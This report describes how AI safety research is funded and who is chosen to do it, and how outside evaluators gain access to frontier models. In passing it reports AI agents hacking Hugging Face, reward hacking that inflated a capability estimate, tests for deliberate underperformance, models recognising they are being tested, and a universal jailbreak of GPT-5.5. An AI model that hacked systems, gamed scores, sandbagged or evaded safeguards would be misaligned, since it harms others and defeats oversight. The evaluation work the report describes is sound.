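# Who Is Chosen to Do and to Judge AI Safety Research, and How the Choice Shapes What Is Studied

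## Who pays for AI safety research and how researchers are chosen

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, technical work such as studying what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and governance research on the laws, standards and agreements that could constrain AI developers. The field is young. A few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand did by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Philanthropic funders, governments and AI companies pay for the research, and each chooses researchers in its own way.

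A research agenda is the set of questions a group or field considers worth studying and the methods it accepts for studying them. One example is AI control, in which researchers assume that a model may be working against its operators and look for ways to use it safely anyway. Selection is any step at which someone decides who may do or judge the research, including invitations, admission to a training programme, hiring, contracts and access to a model.

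An assessor is anyone who judges a proposal, person, paper, model or disputed claim on behalf of others. Grant evaluators judge which proposals or people deserve money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began as a vehicle for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's giving, calls them recommenders. It used twelve in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Model evaluators test an AI system or check what its developer claims about its safety. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit lab Redwood Research, did this kind of work when he helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, mentions the episode in its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Peer reviewers judge other researchers' work. MATS, a research fellowship, uses double-blind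 review, in which neither side knows the other's name, to help decide which fellows may stay on after the first twelve weeks.

### Thirteen private funders

Manifund runs a website where researchers publicly post funding proposals. Its bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, covers thirteen philanthropic funders of AI safety, including Manifund.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Way in for applicants, November 2026 |
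|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Calls on set themes; usually finds grantees itself |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | None for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Occasional calls, none open |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An email address; usually finds grantees itself |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Open application |
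| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Open application |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | None |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Occasional calls, none open |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | Open application |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | Open application |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Open application |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Open application |

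Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of Coefficient's money. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Manifund counts 232 grants for 2025 in the two Coefficient funds that cover AI safety. These grants average about $1.8M and range from $12,000 to $160M.

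The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its "AI resilience" programme, under OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, had three publicly named staff in November 2026. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors and recommends grants for them to fund. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Asia and Europe, and refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. Moskovitz became SFF's second funder in 2026. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, modelled its procedure on SFF's.

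The next largest funders give much less, though the size of a fund doesn't always match the number of people who control it. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) expects to give away $40M with roughly one full-time employee, its founder JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds mainly academic work. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a common source of small grants to individuals, closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

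The 2025 column totals about $566M, of which Coefficient Giving's $409M is 72%. The 2026 column totals about $1,852M, of which Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is 54%. Its share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because the combined total for the other twelve funders rises from $157M to $852M. About half of that $852M comes from five funders with a zero or a blank for 2025: the OpenAI Foundation, Astralis, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact and the GTR AI Safety Fund.

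These percentages are uncertain. Manifund describes many of its entries as best guesses from public information, and the 2026 column mixes money already paid with money that funders plan or hope to give. Longview's $200M was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250M is an estimate based on a June 2026 statement that the Foundation was finalising more than $130M in grants. By 1 November, it had not published a list of them. If the OpenAI Foundation is counted at only $130M and Longview is assumed to repeat its 2025 giving, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be about 63% instead of 54%.

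It is also unclear what Coefficient Giving's figures include. The $409M for 2025 combines a fund devoted to AI with one for "global catastrophic risk" opportunities, which may not concern AI. Coefficient Giving reports $168M for 2024 and $351M for 2025 across technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (the training and recruitment of people for the field). Using $351M instead of $409M would make its 2025 share 69%. The $1 billion for 2026 is probably all for AI. The bulletin's figure comes from a statement about catastrophic risks in general, which normally include engineered pandemics, but the later post is more specific. It says the organisation is on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone, and counts over $150M of biosecurity grants separately. Not all of the money committed in 2026 will pay for work done that year, because some grants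 cover several years. Redwood Research's grant of more than $70M covers two years, and a $68M renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers three.

Double counting has the opposite effect to the optimistic entries. A dollar that Coefficient Giving grants to BlueDot Impact, and that BlueDot then grants to a student, appears twice. Funders listed separately can also share a donor. Moskovitz is paying $29.03M of the $63.13M that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Lightcone Commons' launch announcement listed him as the source of about $5M of its first round. Adding those two sums to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion gives about 56% of the listed money, though not all of Coefficient Giving's money is his and Tuna's.

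The list omits many small donors. The Future of Life Institute, for example, made eight grants worth $7.08M in 2025, and Manifund's database of past grants, Trace, contains more than 800 funders. The larger omissions are government programmes and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, so 72% and 54% are shares of listed philanthropy only.

### Government programmes

Two government programmes for outside researchers stand out in Manifund's notes. One is AI Forge in the United States, run jointly by the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. They work on it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. AI Forge pays for university-led research on interpretability (working out what a model computes internally), control, robustness and assurance. Its second cycle is open to US universities, with abstracts due on 6 November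 2026 and awards of about $1.5M for one year. That is about the size of an average Coefficient Giving grant, but independent researchers and small nonprofit labs cannot lead a bid, so the pool of applicants is different.

Researchers who apply to public programmes for AI safety funding are sometimes also applying, in part, for private money. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27M for research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The fund's backers include governments, AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, but there is no public breakdown of how much each contributes. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others in a 2026 call worth up to $10M for research on the safety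 of many AI agents acting together.

### Funders that take applications and funders that search

Six of the thirteen funders take general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they account for about $142M, or 8%, of the money expected in 2026, about the same share as in 2025. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160M, more than all six combined, and goes to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

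Another six funders, with $710M or 38% of the total, had no open route for AI safety proposals in November 2026: the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences ran three calls for proposals during the year, but all had closed by August. Macroscopic will read an email but does not answer most proposals. Manifund advises people who want AISTOF's money to post a proposal on Manifund's own site, presumably so that Zhang will see it.

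Coefficient Giving falls between the two groups. Its staff usually find grantees through their own research, but in November 2026 it had open calls for training programmes, events and similar "capacity-building" work, and its capacity-building team accepted general applications for relevant projects outside those calls. It had also just started Project Tailwind to find founders of new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 at the earliest stage to $200M or more for an organisation ready to grow. Someone who wants to start an institution can therefore apply, but a scientist seeking funding for a single experiment would do better elsewhere.

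A fund with an open application form may still have insiders judge the applications and screen them before they reach the people who divide the money. SFF has about 40 "Speculators", each with $400,000 to $500,000 to grant quickly on their own judgement. A grant from one of them guarantees a project's eligibility for SFF's main round, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Recommenders then estimate each project's value, and SFF combines their estimates using a method called the S-Process. The funders make the final decision. On 3 October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth because of public statements that it found "contrary to the values of SFF", so evidence about a person can affect funding even after the evaluators have assessed the proposal.

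Some people also have roles at more than one funder. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and is one of the fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh advises the Transformative AI Fund and is also a Lightcone Commons evaluator. Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Counting funders therefore overstates how many separate people make the decisions.

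Competition for small open grants can be strong. Grantmaking.ai, a new scheme hosted by Manifund, received 581 applications in its first round. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects (5.7%) received a total of $1M. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

### Courses and first grants

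A software engineer with no background in AI safety who decides to work on it will probably begin with a course. BlueDot Impact, the best-known provider, has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now hold full-time AI safety jobs, according to 80,000 Hours. Many of them would have joined the field anyway. As an illustration, 80,000 Hours supposes that a course makes each of those people 10% more likely to join, in which case BlueDot would be responsible for about 100 careers. In a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project among the most important influences on their choice of path. At this stage people mostly select themselves, because they find the case for worrying about AI plausible enough to study it in their free time.

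Her first funding might be a Rapid Grant, also from BlueDot. The grants go up to $20,000, the form takes about 15 minutes, and applicants hear back in about five days on average. According to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*, staff look for a worthwhile direction, evidence that the applicant can make progress and a clear use for the money, and applicants are more likely to succeed if they have taken or taught a BlueDot course or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity community. A course isn't required, but the first 77 grants, worth just over $50,000 in total, went mostly to BlueDot's course participants and facilitators, according to BlueDot Impact's *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. Most of these grants paid for computing time, typically a few hundred dollars' worth.

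The programme has since grown much larger. On 1 November 2026 Manifund counted 1,276 BlueDot grants worth $9.15M, nearly all from 2026. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* gives a slightly later total of 1,473 grants worth about $11.9M across four programmes, some of which also cover biosecurity. Of these, 1,359 are Rapid Grants, which total only $4.3M, or about $3,200 each. BlueDot counts awards but not applications, so its figures don't show what share of applications it accepts.

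For a larger step, the engineer could apply for a Career Transition Grant of $20,000 to $200,000, which would let her leave her job and work full time on entering the field. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* invites applicants to use the time to produce research or policy work, test an uncertain career path or fill a gap in their skills. BlueDot had made 84 such grants totalling $5.3M, an average of about $63,000. Coefficient Giving ran its own career transition programme until September 2026, then handed it to BlueDot with a grant to support it. BlueDot therefore took over the decisions, but at least part of the money still came from Coefficient Giving.

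### Mentored fellowships

The next step is usually a fellowship, a few months of research under an established researcher. According to 80,000 Hours, the training organisations Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work. The field had somewhat over a thousand full-time workers in 2025, so the fellows cannot all find jobs in it unless employers grow just as fast.

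Some fellowships are part-time and comparatively easy to enter. One of these, SPAR, pairs applicants with mentors for projects and judges each project application separately. In autumn 2025 it placed 13% of those who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. People who send more applications may also be better prepared, so the number of applications may not explain the whole gap.

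MATS is harder to get into, with an acceptance rate it puts at about 4–7%. It pays for twelve weeks of research in Berkeley or London, including housing, meals and a stipend of $6,400 a month, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. It asks applicants for "clear mission alignment", a record of research or relevant skill, and credible references. By mission alignment it means a commitment to reducing catastrophic risk from AI rather than a general wish for a career in AI, and it expects applicants to already know the main accounts of how AI could go wrong.

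MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis, tracks applicants through each stage of the Summer 2026 round. It is not on the programme's own website, which is a reason for some caution, but its overall acceptance rate falls within the published range and its number of offers is consistent with the 120 places announced in MATS's *Summer 2026*.

| Point reached | People | Who or what made the cut |
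|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | A language model, against a minimum standard |
| Reached mentors' review | 804 | Scores that a language model gave under set rubrics |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | Mentors |
| Ranked by at least one mentor group | 189 | Mentors |
| Received an offer | 126 | Mentors' rankings |

Of the 2,077 people who got no offer, 1,399 dropped out before any mentor reviewed them. A companion analysis, MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, counts 1,059 people at the mentors' stage instead of 804 and does not explain the difference. Even by that count, more than half of the unsuccessful applicants got no further than the stages where a language model did the scoring. The companion analysis also shows that 108 people took up their offers.

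For the empirical track, by far the most popular, the second-stage score was weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. The research-skills part counted in full if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the research groups she had chosen, at 85% if it was adjacent and at 60% if it was distant. A strong researcher from a distant field could therefore lose up to a fifth of the total score before any mentor saw her application.

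Offer rates also varied by track. Of the 1,683 applicants who chose the empirical track, 107 received an offer (6.4%), compared with 36 of 687 in theory (5.2%) and 17 of 445 in policy and strategy (3.8%). These figures overlap because applicants could enter several tracks. Competition has intensified overall. The Summer 2026 pool of about 2,200 applicants was the largest of the five cohorts in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and the smallest pool was 878.

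To see how well such procedures pick out good researchers, MATS (2026), the overview of the same set of analyses, compared earlier applicants' files with the ratings mentors later gave them. The files explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, predicted admission fairly well but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. References from AI safety organisations helped an applicant more than any other type of reference. Mentors could rate only the people who were admitted, however, so a test may look useless because the comparison includes only people who had already passed it. The ratings are also a rough measure, since fellows who did well on one dimension tended to do well on all of them.

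MATS has already changed the procedure for the cohort that starts in January 2027. All applicants now give written answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the empirical track then take up to two standard assessments, one of research judgement and one of technical skill, while applicants to the other tracks go directly to choosing research groups. Mentors still do the final ranking, which a matching process combines with the applicants' preferences.

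Newcomers can still be chosen. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a first-person account by someone who won a place with OpenAI's safety team for autumn 2026 with no machine-learning experience on their résumé.

### Who chooses the mentors

Applicants can only join the research groups on offer, so the choice of mentors strongly influences which agendas a cohort will work on. MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which its staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. For the winter of 2024–25, the staff listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 took part. These came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think-tanks and grantmakers. Eighty-seven researchers applied to be mentors, and the advisors rated them from 1 to 10, mostly within their own specialities. Applicants rated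 7 or higher were generally accepted. The staff also picked some of those rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to offset biases they suspected in the advisor panel.

Interpretability researchers made up 28% of applicants for mentor positions but 18% of those accepted, while the share for oversight and control rose from 21% to 29%. MATS accepted 7 of 24 applicants in interpretability and 11 of 18 in oversight and control. The accepted interpretability mentors took more fellows on average than the other mentors, so 18 of the 77 fellows (23%) still ended up in that area. It is unclear from these figures whether the advisors preferred one agenda to another or saw stronger candidates in it. MATS at first kept the advisors' names private so that they could be frank. After readers argued that nobody could check whether anonymous advisors deserved trust, it published the names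 of ten of the twelve.

### From fellowship to job or organisation

MATS fellows can apply for a further six to twelve months of funded research. Selection depends on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work so far, and MATS says that more than 80% of fellows who apply are accepted. Admission to the program itself is more selective. Of the alumni who finished before 2026, 75% now work in AI safety or security.

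Companies also run fellowships. Anthropic's began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, with Anthropic researchers as mentors. The intake planned for January 2027 lasts four months and has five tracks, including one for AI safety. Applicants need strong Python programming skills but no doctorate, publications or machine-learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from a university careers office. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that 25% to 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received full-time offers from the company.

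At this stage, an employer decides whether to hire the engineer, and can judge her by months of her research and her mentors' opinion. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but that only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to have several offers at once. Jobs can therefore go unfilled even when many people apply.

The number of nonprofit jobs depends in turn on grants to organisations. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its funding commitments for 2025 would let it grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and take on at least 20 fellows a year. Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF.

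At Coefficient Giving, one grantmaker investigates a proposal, and a typical grant then needs only one other person's active approval. Staff switched to this process to speed up decisions and leave them to the people who know the most about the case. They approved an initial $10M for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation with him. He is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Staff also encourage organisations they already support to come back with larger plans, and say that the main limit on their giving is staff time. Grantmakers at this level rely on a track record, a plan and their own knowledge of the people, and there need not be any competing applicants.

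An organisation that wins such a grant goes on to select others. FAR.AI will choose its own researchers and fellows with the new money. It also advises SFF, one of the field's main funders and one of its own, on other applicants. In 2026 SFF's managers began to consult a panel of nine organisations, including FAR.AI, about contested grants, though the panel's opinions do not bind SFF. FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave was among the advisors who rated prospective mentors for MATS, which trains new researchers. MATS required its advisors to declare conflicts of interest.

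## Who evaluates AI models, and on what terms

A funder picks its grant evaluators, and applicants have no say. In model evaluation, by contrast, the company that built the model usually invites outsiders to test it, or accepts their offer to do so, and then negotiates what they may see and publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reported that most outside assessments used only public information and products. Companies that gave evaluators more access did so through individual contracts, and the terms were rarely public. Several companies and evaluators have since published their terms.

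### How a company commissions an evaluation

Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, has published one of the fullest accounts of an evaluator's terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms on which it agreed, in November 2026, to spend six weeks inside OpenAI.

OpenAI picked Transluce as one of four organisations for the first phase of its programme. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The two sides then agreed that Transluce would study OpenAI's alignment evaluations, the tests OpenAI uses to check whether a trained model deceives or manipulates people, or "reward hacks", meaning that it earns a high score through a shortcut the test's designers did not intend. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for the computing and supplies devices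 and desks.

From early December, Transluce's staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will be able to read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), many transcripts of earlier training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

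OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise has editorial control, except that it cannot publish results about models OpenAI has kept internal. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives fail to settle. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the Foundation has a stake in OpenAI, so the final appeal is heard within the same group of organisations.

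Some of these visits are longer than six weeks and others are shorter. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack at first had two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

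Before 2026, evaluators were usually commissioned only to test a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Biosecurity evaluators at the nonprofit SecureBio still do this, and ask for a version as close as possible to the one the public will get. They also ask for a version without safety filters or safety training, which shows what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

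Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests come too late for some dangers. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and the Hugging Face incident arose well before the final version existed. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company. This would create more work for organisations like Apollo, though the argument's validity doesn't depend on who makes it.

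### The five parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so it helps to look at five things separately:

- appointment: who picks the organisation and the individuals;
- pay: who covers salaries and computing;
- access: which models, records and staff the evaluator can reach;
- choice of question: who decides what to investigate;
- right to publish: who can cut, delay or block the findings.

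A company's own safety team has the best access but the least independence, because the company's managers hire the team, pay it, set its tasks and decide what to release.

An outside contractor earns money from the company it examines. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays directly for the work, which Accenture's AI business Faculty carries out, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also had a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture presumably doesn't meet.

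The nonprofits mostly try to avoid developers' money. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own and investigates incidents, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71M in six months, a large sum for an evaluator and slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give away in all of 2026. METR has accepted non-cash help from developers, however. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies gave it computing credits and some non-public access. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. A nonprofit that turns down company money depends on philanthropic funders instead. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that the problem "as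 always, is money" and doubted that evaluators yet had a workable business model.

Government institutes don't need money from developers or donors. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But public money doesn't give an institute a right to access models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's counterpart, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. A government can also change what its institute studies. In 2025 the US government redirected the Center towards national security, including hidden weaknesses in foreign adversaries' AI systems. Brundage and colleagues think an independent auditor has to be free from political as well as commercial influence.

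| Evaluator | Appointment | Pay | Access | Choice of question | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | Company | Company | Widest | Company | Company decides |
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR's so far | Set out in the partnership | Less than METR's so far |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's own funds, if it follows Anthropic's plan for nonprofits | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Wide: risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; narrow cuts that METR may criticise |
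| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, down to individuals | No fee; OpenAI pays for computing | Selected models and records | One group of OpenAI's tests | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI may request cuts |
| UK AISI | Government body that needs the developer's cooperation | Public money | Varies with the developer | AISI, within its government's priorities | Publishes its own reports |

None of the outside evaluators in the table is independent in all five respects. METR has the strongest position of those working inside a company, and it is there because Anthropic chose it. AISI is the only one that no company appoints or pays, but it has no permanent place inside a developer.

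Even an evaluator that is free to test as it chooses may rely on the developer's materials. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to comply with every kind of malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. Using OpenAI's requests probably made the test easier to run and its results easier to compare, but it also meant that OpenAI chose the requests used to judge its own safeguards.

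### Standards written by evaluators

There was no common rule for outside assessments, so the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations, wrote one. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for these assessments. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has published an account of how it meets each condition.

Evaluators must first obtain enough access and resources to do the job. SecureBio discloses which versions of a model it could access and for how long, and states in its report if its access or resources were insufficient. Evaluators must also minimise conflicts of interest. SecureBio discloses any payment, refuses any that depends on the results, and gives developers no organisational or financial control over its research.

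Analytic autonomy means that the evaluator picks the methods and writes up the evidence. SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance so that they can point out confidential business information. The evaluator's methods and results must be clear enough for a reader to interpret. For SecureBio, this includes naming the tests, the tools the model could use and the scores.

Evaluators must also protect sensitive information. SecureBio removes genuine intellectual property and material that could help someone do harm, and states whether the cuts affect its conclusions. It does not let developers make cuts that hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

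SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that no developer sees and compares a model's scores on those tasks with its scores on the others. A large gap would suggest that the other tasks were in the model's training data. SecureBio also gives developers only overall statistics, so that they can't train a model to answer particular questions.

According to SecureBio, AEF-1 lets the developer choose the evaluator, and an evaluator can follow its principles only as far as its contracts allow. SecureBio says it follows AEF-1's practices in every model assessment. It is also reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, under terms that require Anthropic's approval before publication. Reviewing a chapter may not count as a model assessment, in which case these terms don't contradict SecureBio's statement. But if Anthropic withheld its approval, readers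 might never learn what SecureBio had found. Transluce uses AEF-1 more modestly, as a template for disclosing the conditions it worked under.

AEF-1 concerns how an evaluator behaves. Brundage and colleagues (48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce) proposed AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which grade how much confidence an audit can support.

AAL-1 matches the best practice of early 2026. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and an assessment of risk across the whole company, including its decisions and security. At AAL-4, the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The proposal recommends AAL-1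 for the most capable systems in general and AAL-2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced companies.

METR's position at Anthropic looks close to AAL-2. Transluce's pilot, which covers one family of tests, looks closer to AAL-1, even though its staff will work in OpenAI's offices and read material that few outsiders have seen.

An audit can reach a high level of assurance even when the process for appointing the auditor is weak, so Brundage and colleagues add separate safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but had not settled on one.

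### What developers ask of evaluators

Developers tend to describe good outside evaluation in terms of method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sees third-party assessments as a complement to internal ones. According to its technical report on members' practices, outsiders may confirm a developer's results, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Members use these assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developers.

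The most detailed statement is OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). It asks evaluators to say whether a test supports the claim that a model can do something, that a safeguard holds, or that one model outperforms another. It also asks them to describe the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry, because a weak harness can hide an ability. A low limit on how much text the model can process can also hide an ability. In one of AISI's hacking tests, raising that limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit.

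OpenAI also wants evaluators to check whether a score measures what it appears to measure. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After its reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developers to block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. Apollo could see this only because OpenAI had shared the reasoning traces, as it has done with Apollo and METR since GPT-5.

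These demands are sensible, and they also affect who can afford to evaluate models. An evaluator without a strong harness or a large budget may report an ability as weaker than it is. OpenAI helps by sharing advice on getting the best performance from its models, and it asks anyone evaluating their capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. The playbook has no terms for evaluators' appointment, pay or right to publish.

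In September, OpenAI addressed how outside assessors should publish their findings, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the document would give companies time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it and let them request redactions. Ahmad also asks outsiders to examine OpenAI's "safety cases", structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of a given activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff kept to the conditions on which the argument depends. This work is demanding, but assessors would still start from an argument written by the company.

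Anthropic's list is closer to the five parts of independence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise, independence from the company (including no equity in it), enough access, and freedom to publish. It does not ask that someone outside the company appoint them.

### Access and security

An evaluator who can only send a model questions and read its answers has black-box access. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training data and the development records. Deeper access lets an evaluator check more of a company's claims, but it also exposes more material to theft.

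Hurel and colleagues, working at the British defence think-tank RUSI with support from Google, consulted 39 experts and identified seven kinds of security risk. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or learn how to get round its safeguards. An evaluator could leak material by accident, lose its login details to an attacker or still have access after the job ends. Their framework rates the severity of each risk for six kinds of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure. A company can then match its precautions to the access it gives, for example by setting time limits or showing evaluators only what they need.

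Small organisations are plausible targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and in the second, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case, but a breach could expose far more at an evaluator with access to an unreleased model.

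To judge a risk, an evaluator needs some of the same information that a company wants to protect. Details of how a company trained a model can reveal a commercial secret and also show whether the training rewarded deception. A person familiar with past talks between companies and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction protects security or spares the company embarrassment.

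Companies and evaluators have found partial ways round this. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to mark where its conclusions rely on non-public evidence, which helps readers see how much of the judgement they are taking on trust.

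### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Reuters reported in October that both wanted considerable control over what the evaluators could publish, though a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had become more open as talks went on.

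Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to internal tools at Anthropic. Staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The evaluators can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work.

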